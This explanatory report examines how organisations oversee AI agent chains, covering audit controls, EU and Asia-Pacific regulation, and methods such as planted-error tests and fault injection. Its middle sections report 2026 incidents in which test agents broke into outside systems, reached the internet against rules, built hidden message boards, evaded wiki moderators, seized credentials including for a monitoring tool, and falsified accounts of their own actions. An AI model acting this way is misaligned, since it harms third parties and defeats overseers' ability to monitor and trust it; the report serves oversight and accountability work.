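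Passi and Singh conclude that people can oversee an agent only if they know what it can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and can intervene in time. They want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its credentials, order a rerun, read the traces and contest a result before anyone relies on it. Those people also need training, relevant expertise and working hours set aside for the job.

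The laboratory met most of these conditions. The team's job was to evaluate agents, it could repeat a run, and no customer was waiting for a payment. Even so, a wrong method nearly passed. The claims reviewers have less time and may have no access to the traces, so they would probably do worse.

The fieldwork illustrates the four conditions but doesn't test them, because nobody compared laboratories that met them with laboratories that didn't. Passi also co-wrote both the paper by Mitchell and colleagues and the interview study of developers, so the agreement between these works is not independent confirmation.

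### How a warning becomes normal

Organisations sometimes see warnings and carry on. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how this can happen in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but from 1981 engineers found such damage after several flights. They examined it, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and accepted the risk. Each safe return seemed to support that judgement, and they came to accept more damage.

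Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the procedures, and their idea of what was normal gradually changed. Each step looked to them like a small extension of the last, although outsiders could see how far the practice had moved from the original standard. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

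To apply the idea to agents, we need evidence that people repeatedly noticed a departure from a standard, examined it and accepted it. The 47 percent in EY's survey don't fit well, because a company that bypasses governance to meet a deadline knows it is breaking its own rule, which is closer to the explanation Vaughan rejected.

In a Cequence survey reported by Global Security Mag, 65 percent of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, while 92 percent were confident in their governance frameworks. More than half of the incidents were near misses, caught before they did damage. People may have come to treat such incidents as normal, or they may have concluded, correctly, that their controls worked. A single survey can't show whether their standard for an acceptable incident has changed over time.

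The decline in code review at the company studied by He and colleagues is a better match, because reduced review continued while visible quality held up. But we don't know whether reviewing less was dangerous, and it also makes warning signs harder to find, whereas NASA's engineers had damaged O-rings to examine.

The rising wear deduction doesn't fit, since nobody noticed a warning they could explain away. Another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, fits much better. She used the term for the way hierarchy and the division of work keep people from understanding what others know, even if nobody is hiding anything. The insurer's computers hold every figure needed to detect the rising deduction, but no one has the job of putting them together.

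### Who takes the blame

When something goes wrong, an organisation may blame the person closest to the system, even if that person had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

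One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts gave too little attention to how automation had left them unprepared to take over.

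This pattern is already partly visible with agents, as people hold formal responsibility but often have little control. Passi and Singh point out that when OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT, it told users they were "always in control". The claims reviewer's name is on 2,000 approvals a day, though no one could properly check that many claims.

The third part, misplaced blame, lacks evidence, so the moral crumple zone is a reasonable warning about agents but not yet a finding. Passi and Singh warn about misplaced blame, but their fieldwork doesn't describe anyone at the laboratory taking the blame for an agent's failure. To show that it happens, someone would need to compare disciplinary decisions and public statements after incidents with what the people involved could have done.

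Fear of blame could already do harm. A reviewer who finds an error in last month's letters has to report a mistake in work they approved. If they expect punishment, they may keep quiet, and the insurer loses one of its few sources of information about the chain.

### Managers never saw every step of human work

A sceptic could say that none of this is new. The manager of a department with 67 assessors couldn't watch them all either, and the assessors didn't record most of their reasoning. She relied on controls that didn't require her to see everything, and some of those controls also work for agents.

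| Control | With human assessors | With the claims chain |
|---|---|---|
| Separated duties | One employee sets the payment and another releases it | Works if the agents have separate credentials, but two agents may share the same misconception |
| Limits on authority | Large payments need a senior colleague's approval | Works well, because software can enforce the limit every time |
| Audit trail | Forms, signatures and notes in the file | Works, and can be far more detailed |
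| Comparing colleagues | Unusual decisions stand out from those of others | Mostly fails, because copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake |
| Personal consequences | A dishonest or careless assessor can lose their job | Fails, because an agent has nothing to lose |

Speed and copying spread a single misunderstanding across many more claims. If one assessor misreads a rule that applies to every claim, the mistake affects 30 claims a day, or 150 in a working week. If the assessment agent misreads it, the mistake affects 10,000 claims in the same week. A supervisor or a customer with a similar claim may notice the assessor's mistake because the other 66 assessors decide differently, whereas the agent's decisions all agree with one another, so its mistake looks like company policy.

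The insurer can withdraw a faulty agent, but that prospect won't make the agent more careful beforehand. Consequences have to fall on the people who choose, configure and approve agents. If they fall instead on whoever happened to sign the letter, the insurer creates the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

Nobody has to see every step, as the sceptic says. Human departments have also hidden fraud and error for years, and Vaughan's case happened without AI agents. But if an insurer replaces its assessors with AI agents and leaves its controls unchanged, those controls will still rely on colleagues differing from one another and facing personal consequences, which no longer protects the insurer.

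### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 mainly addresses the makers, who must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias, which overseers should be able to remain aware of.

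Article 26 requires organisations that deploy such systems to follow the maker's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it poses a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities. They must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control, which may not include those of an agent that an insurer buys from a supplier. These duties resemble the conditions that Passi and Singh set out, although Article 26 doesn't say how much time a reviewer should have.

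Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

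An EU insurer with the same claims chain might not have these duties. For insurance, the AI Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, not the settlement of car repair claims. The Act also treats financial institutions as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules in existing financial law. Financial regulators may therefore matter more to the claims manager than the AI Act.

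The Monetary Authority of Singapore has gone further than most regulators in writing down what it expects. Its guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes that they expressly cover AI agents. Each institution should keep an inventory of its AI uses that records the approved uses and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). It should also assess each system's risk, considering how much autonomy the system has and what could happen if it performs badly. The institution remains accountable even if another company built or runs the AI.

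MAS expects institutions to have the inventory and the system for managing risk in place by 7 October 2027, and controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight a year later. Such guidelines are not binding law, but MAS can consider an institution's compliance when assessing its risk. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) summarises a proposed framework for controlling agents' actions in finance, which MAS had already worked on with banks and technology companies.

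APRA likewise expects an inventory, and clear ownership from design to decommissioning. It decided against new requirements for now, but said it expects institutions to significantly improve how they monitor and control the technology they use. It has also warned that it may take enforcement action against those that manage AI risks poorly. This could change the claims manager's decision about the daily sample. The sample would still add $2,000 to her costs, but if she skipped it, a regulator might now ask why.

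## How late organisations learned what their agents had done in 2026

A regulator who wants to know how well the insurer can see what its agents do could start by counting the days between an agent's action and when someone responsible for the agent learns of it. In 2026, several companies and one government published enough dates for outsiders to calculate this delay.

How late an organisation learned what its agents had done depends on whose knowledge counts as the organisation's. Suppose an insurer's payment letter agent sends a patient's medical report to the wrong customer on 1 March. A developer notices this in a trace on 20 March, the claims manager hears of it on 2 April, and the insurer tells the patient on 10 April. The insurer took 19 days to find out if the developer's knowledge counts, and 32 if only the manager's does. The patient waited 40 days, but the last eight passed because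 the insurer chose when to tell the patient, which is a separate problem from operational blindness.

### Records that nobody had read

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

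OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. The evidence had gone unread for up to 54 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the review followed the revelation that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Without that incident, the record might have stayed unread for much longer.

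OpenAI waited at least 29 more days. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. The public learned of it on 24 September, when the prime minister also promised to examine why government systems had missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

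On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon also thought staff had seen the breach as a technical situation and so had looked for technical contacts.

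Services Australia reacted similarly, rating the incident as "low" impact. When one of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its head of information security replied that verifying and containing the problem had come first. Both organisations treated the event mainly as a software weakness, so the news went first to the people who handle those.

After OpenAI's email arrived, the agency's security team went through the agency's own logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

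Anthropic's records had gone unread for longer. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its own agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and had found all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it told its testing partner and began contacting the affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

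A two-day search found evidence that had been available for 12 to 16 weeks. In four of the runs, the model reached the same company and a database with several hundred rows of real data, and eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. Anyone who had read one of those transcripts to the end would have seen that something was wrong.

Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched were involved, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. The search found them because Anthropic now knew to look for signs that a model had reached the internet. Until then, Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had both believed that the test machines were offline. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and concedes that live monitoring or a more thorough reading of the logs could have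 exposed the mistake earlier.

### Contact that nobody expected

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face could tell an autonomous agent system had done it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not know which model was involved.

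OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know they were relevant to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how a security alert on 19 July led the company to its own agents. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and said its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

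By these dates, OpenAI learned of the intrusion seven to nine days after it happened. That makes the company look more alert than it was, because the agents' unexpected behaviour had begun two months earlier:

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages.
- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent using such notes, and sees agents reaching the internet against the rules.
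- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test whose agents are using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** The agents' activity has brought the store down. Responders find signs of a serious compromise, but the leaders in charge don't know about the message board or its significance.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests.
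- **8 July:** Agents build a new message board.

OpenAI learned late what its agents had done, even though it had records and people had read some of them. An internal team and the responders each saw part of the problem, but what they knew didn't reach the people who decided whether the tests should continue. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy describes this better than her normalisation of deviance, because one decision to let a test continue isn't enough to show that a standard had slipped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

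Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement that partly explains the delay. OpenAI had historically treated misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. A researcher who sees agents leaving each other notes may then consider it an interesting finding, even though a security team would want to know the same day.

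### How large the unwatched exchange was

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, examined the episode on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents took part in the main message board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

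The agents also organised themselves into what was in effect a chain, with an orchestrator that nobody had appointed. While it was active, that agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 runs at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. A list of running agents would not have shown the chain, because each agent would have appeared as a separate test.

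The investigation also gives an idea of how hard such records are to read. The researchers had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They spent six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

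In about 7 percent of the transcripts assessed, agents had also falsified small parts of the account of their own actions. They mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check for cheating. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. An organisation that relies on traces therefore has to keep both the traces and its monitoring tools out of the agents' reach.

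OpenAI set the period the researchers could examine and was able to redact non-public information. The researchers took no payment and say they stand by their conclusions, but they admit that when they made judgement calls about wording, they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

OpenAI later tested the automatic review system it uses in its products on a set of the transcripts, and says the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. If the result holds, the company already had a suitable tool for reviewing these records but had not applied it to the tests where it was most needed.

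### A wiki that strangers had to reconstruct

OpenAI's agents also communicated on a third party's website, DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years before the agents added roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. According to Fortune (2026), one agent responded by posting a workaround where the others could find it.

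The public learned of this on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report. They had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour.

It is harder to say when OpenAI found out. The agents stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the wiki. The researchers infer from these visits that employees had discovered the activity and shut the agents down, which is plausible but not certain. If the inference is correct, OpenAI knew by then what its agents had done on the wiki and chose to stay publicly silent for a long time.

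### Two cases from ordinary business

Most companies don't test agents on hacking tasks, so cases from everyday work would be more useful to the insurer, but few of them come with dates. In March 2026, an agent that Meta used internally exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. They don't say who noticed or how. Two hours is very fast compared with the other cases, but an insurer's agent chain running around the clock would handle about 170 claims in that time.

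The other case is an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Press reports linked it to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon disputed this and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The two accounts may be compatible, since a person's mistake can allow an agent to make a harmful change. A company can notice an outage at once and still be arguing months later about whether its agent caused it.

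### The delays compared

The table shows how long each organisation took to learn what its own agents had done. It leaves out the AWS outage because the dispute there is about the cause.

| Case | Act | When the operator knew | Delay | Who noticed | Records and mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: exposed data | March | Two hours later | 2 hours | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic: three breaches | From April | 23–24 July | About 12–16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic, searching old runs | Transcripts, unread |
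| OpenAI: first message board | From 12 May | Late May (one team); after 5 July (incident leaders) | About 2 weeks; more than 7 weeks | An internal team, later a security tool | Messages and transcripts; unwatched interaction, and warnings that didn't reach the leaders |
| OpenAI: German wiki | By June | Not established | Unknown | Moderators, then outside researchers | The wiki's edit history; unwatched interaction |
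| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, searching old runs | Run records and agency logs, unread |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days | Hugging Face, then an OpenAI alert | Logs at both companies; unwatched interaction |

Missing records explain little of the delay. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, and the METR data had gaps, but Anthropic and OpenAI had kept enough records to find the breaches once they searched. Nobody had read those records earlier, partly because there were so many. The companies also believed that their agents were offline or isolated, so they had no reason to search for contact with the outside world or with other agents.

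The six discoveries in the table were also not fully independent. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and said so publicly, which helped OpenAI recognise its own agents. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and OpenAI's review of old runs then uncovered the Medicare breach. OpenAI's alert of 19 July had a separate cause, so the company might have found the intrusion by itself. But if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, several dates in the third column would probably be later, and some cases might still be unknown.

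By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search about 50 petabytes of data, in a review that reaches back to November 2025, according to Information Age. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents. The insurer can't use such costs as an excuse, because its claims chain produces 17 gigabytes a day and would need about 8,000 years to produce as much data as OpenAI is searching.

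Monitoring during a run seems to shorten the delay. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitored training runs in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. KBC reports that this allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, compared with the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. This is only one example, and it comes from the company's own testimony.

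### What the disclosed cases leave out

Nearly all the long delays come from training runs or tests, and some of those tests ran with safeguards deliberately switched off. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. The insurer should therefore not expect its letter agent to break into another company. The delays may matter more to the insurer than the acts, because a wrong payment, like a breach, stays hidden when nobody reads the trace. But AI developers run far more agents than an insurer does and have more expertise in reading traces, so their delays can't be used to forecast anyone else's.

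Several of the cases also provide little evidence about chains of agents. The Medicare breach and the Meta case each involved a single agent, and Anthropic's six runs were separate from one another. These cases are evidence that organisations can be blind to what one agent does. Only the message boards and the wiki show agents affecting one another without anyone watching, and in both cases the agents had built the connection themselves. None of the cases involves an ordinary business pipeline in which a designer planned the handoffs and lost track of the results.

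The table can't include a breach that nobody has found. If an agent opened private files in March and no one has read the trace, the delay is already longer than any listed here. The average delay in the known cases could therefore be too short. It could also be too long, because a mistake someone catches in ten minutes rarely becomes news. METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but a list of documented incidents can't correct for either problem.

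Even public databases may obscure the delay. The AI Incident Database (2026), a catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the Anthropic breaches to 30 July, the day of their first public disclosure. A researcher who relied on that date would conclude that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on the day they occurred.

Searches for older incidents can also miss some of them. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search finds only what it is designed to detect, and Anthropic has not said how many known breaches its method would have missed.

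### When a reporting deadline would start

On 10 November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government released the recommendations but not the findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty to report and set no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation could follow in 2027. OpenAI has said it would welcome mandatory reporting.

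The effect of a reporting deadline depends heavily on when it starts. If the law had given companies 72 hours from learning of a breach, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August instead of 10 September, and the government would have heard after at most 57 days instead of 83. Anthropic would have had to change little, because it contacted the affected organisations about three days after it found the breaches. The months in which its transcripts went unread would not have counted towards the 72 hours.

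A deadline of this kind speeds up companies that already know something. It does not shorten the time before they find out, and it could even give them a reason not to look, since the deadline does not start until someone reads the agents' records. A law could fix this by also requiring companies to examine the records of risky agents within a fixed number of days.

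## How to test whether an organisation can see its own pipeline

A duty to examine agents' records is only useful if reviewers can tell when something is wrong. The insurer can measure whether its staff can. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the review queue, asking reviewers to reconstruct finished cases, and deliberately causing faults between agents. Shi and DiFranzo add questions that follow a single action from permission to appeal.

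### Planting errors and counting the catches

Suppose the insurer's reviewers check a random sample of 200 claims a day, with ten minutes for each. The insurer could measure their detection rate as follows:

1. An experienced assessor outside the review team takes 40 correct claims and puts one mistake into each, such as a wrong excess or a missing engineer's inspection.
2. Software adds two of these claims to the sample each day for 20 working days.
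3. The reviewers know that the sample contains planted errors, but not where. They work at their normal pace.
4. Software notes whether the reviewer stopped or corrected each planted error, then removes the claim before any customer receives a letter.

If the reviewers catch 12 of the 40, the estimated detection rate p is 30 percent. With only n = 40 planted errors, chance may have affected this figure a good deal. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express that uncertainty, is

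(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 18 to 45 percent. Narrowing it to about 5 points either side of the estimate would require about 320 planted errors.

The insurer can use the detection rate, d, to estimate how many errors nobody has found. Suppose the reviewers also reported 36 real errors among the 4,000 real claims they checked that month. If they catch only a share d of the errors, those claims contained about 36/d. Without this correction, the insurer would put the error rate at 0.9 percent, or 18 of the 2,000 claims the chain handles each day.

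| Detection rate | Errors in the 4,000 claims | Errors the reviewers missed | Wrong claims per day in the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 80 | 44 | 40 |
| 30% | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| 18% | 200 | 164 | 100 |

The table treats the 36 as exact, but that number is also subject to chance, so the insurer probably has between 35 and 105 wrong claims a day.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

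The calculation assumes that reviewers catch planted and real errors equally often. Suppose the 40 planted errors were 20 wrong amounts and 20 omissions, and the reviewers caught 11 of the wrong amounts but only one omission. If 80% of the chain's real errors are omissions, the detection rate for real errors is 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5%, or 15%. The 36 reported errors then imply 240 in the sample instead of 120. The insurer should report the detection rate for each type of error separately.

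Omissions may well be the hardest type of error to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer parallel to the insurer's reviewers. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, and the instructions had warned that code could pass these checks and still be wrong. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39 percent), and the rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task. In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how confident they are can't replace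 testing them.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of defects resolved rose from 28 to 51 percent. Every participant received this feedback, so practice alone might explain the rise. Still, the result suggests that an insurer could use planted errors to train reviewers as well as measure them, if it tells them afterwards what they missed.

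The insurer should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who queried every claim would catch all 40 planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of correct outputs. They often noticed a problem without changing their own rating. An insurer that counted its reviewers' doubts instead of corrected payments would therefore overestimate how many wrong payments they prevent.

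Reid and colleagues suggest using past cases instead of invented errors. An assessor with plenty of time decides what the right answer was in each case, and the insurer checks which errors reviewers had caught under their normal load. These errors are real, but the assessor has to rework many claims to find enough of them and may also miss some.

### Reconstructing a finished claim

Planted errors show whether reviewers notice a wrong result. To test whether reviewers can find out how the chain produced a result, Reid and colleagues propose giving them a random sample of finished cases. The reviewers explain what happened and why, what evidence the agents used, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation scores their accuracy, the time they took, the handoffs they missed and how confident they were.

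For the disputed $1,150 payment, a reviewer might report that the agents subtracted a $500 excess and $250 for wear. This answer matches the letter but would earn only partial marks. A full answer would add that $245 of the wear deduction was the previous month's average and the other $5 was rounding.

Someone with ample time and access to every record has to prepare the correct answer. If that person can't work it out either, the insurer needs to improve its records rather than its reviewers.

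The correct answer also can't come from the trace alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the log showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. The insurer should therefore check the reconstruction against the payment system and the original documents.

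Better displays may help people understand a trace faster without making them more accurate. In the third study, a new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reviewer could likewise describe every step of a claim correctly and still approve the wrong payment, so the insurer should also ask whether the payment was right.

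### Breaking a handoff on purpose

Reviewers see only what reaches them, so the insurer also needs to know which faults the chain stops by itself. It can run 100 old claims with known correct payments through a copy of the chain, then run them again after introducing one fault at one handoff, such as deleting the excess from the policy lookup agent's message. Each claim can end in a correct payment, a halt with an alert, or a wrong payment with no alert. To test the organisation as well as the chain, the insurer can show the claims manager only her usual dashboard for each run and ask which run had the fault.

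Comparing the two runs matters because agents also make mistakes when no fault has been planted. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each planted fault in the trace at the handoff where it occurred, so testers can tell planted faults from the agents' own mistakes.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method on a large scale in *When Messages Go Wrong*, planting 15,882 faults in the messages between agents across 100 tasks such as online shopping and software repair. The task failed in 80.2 percent of these runs. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent were silent: the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The silent share was 76.2 percent when the fault removed part of a message but left it readable, and zero when the final handoff of evidence never arrived.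 An insurer that tests only for lost messages would therefore learn little about the faults it is most likely to miss.

In a straight line of agents, 3.3 percent of runs with a planted fault succeeded. The rate was 53 percent when the agent making the final decision also received the evidence directly. This somewhat overstates the benefit of the direct route, because the evidence sent that way was copied before the fault was introduced. In the claims chain, the equivalent would be to send the invoice and the policy straight to the assessment agent. This would protect against a damaged handoff, but not against an outdated policy in the database.

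Some of the failures were also counted under a strict standard. One silent failure had the correct final answer but was counted because the evidence for that answer was missing.

### Following one payment through seven stages

Unlike the first three tests, which produce rates, the diagnostic by Shi and DiFranzo describes where control over a particular action breaks down. Its questions cover seven stages and are applied here to the $1,150 payment, with answers the insurer might plausibly find.

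| Stage | Question | What the insurer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, and for how long? | The manager approved a deduction of $200, adjusted for prices. Nobody approved $250. |
| Action | Which step had the consequence? | The release of the money. The letter only explained it. |
| Trace | What connects the request to the result, and who can see it? | A complete log, which the customer can't read. |
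| Checkpoint | Where could someone still have stopped it? | Only in the daily sample, which didn't include this claim. |
| Validation | Who or what checked it, using which evidence? | A rule confirmed the arithmetic, using the $250 that the agents supplied. |
| Recovery | Who can repair the effect? | The insurer can pay this customer the difference, but would have to search for the others. |
| Contestation | How can the affected person get a review? | The customer can complain, but the letter has no number that leads to the log. |

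The diagnostic shows that none of this insurer's controls protected this payment, although a list of them (logs, rules, human review and a complaints line) would make the insurer look well controlled. Shi and DiFranzo suggest using the diagnostic before deployment for each class of action, and afterwards for individual actions. They don't want it to become seven approval prompts, and accept that a step that only reads data may need few of the stages.

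The diagnostic doesn't certify that a system is safe, and it isn't presented as a way to predict incidents. It also hasn't been shown to give the same answers when two people apply it. The insurer could check this by having two people apply it separately to the same ten payments and comparing their answers.

### Limiting and sorting the reviewers' work

An organisation that scores low on these tests can set a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk, as Reid and colleagues recommend. Above that limit, it should slow the chain, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

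Some evidence suggests that more checking finds more errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed drafts by other models that each contained one wrong figure. It caught none of the errors without looking anything up, 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who resolved a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Fixing the defect may account for part of that difference. Neither experiment limited people's workloads, so the results don't show where the insurer should set the limit.

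An organisation could test whether load affects error detection by varying the load and comparing detection rates. To reliably detect a fall from 30 to 20 percent, it would need about 290 planted errors at each of two loads. At two planted errors a day, this would take about 290 working days, or more than a year.

Sorting claims by risk lets reviewers spend their limited time on the most important ones. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and have people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, unusual or uncertain. How well this works depends on how well the claims are sorted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's. For the insurer, that would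 mean reviewing 784 claims a day instead of 592.

If cases are sorted wrongly, errors can also go unnoticed among those nobody reviews. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 did so by adding ordinary review. Even with perfect flagging, the figures were 21 and 27, because the AI could not detect some types of error. The simulation did not test agents, but it supports still checking a random sample of the claims classed as safe.

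### Stopping before the irreversible step

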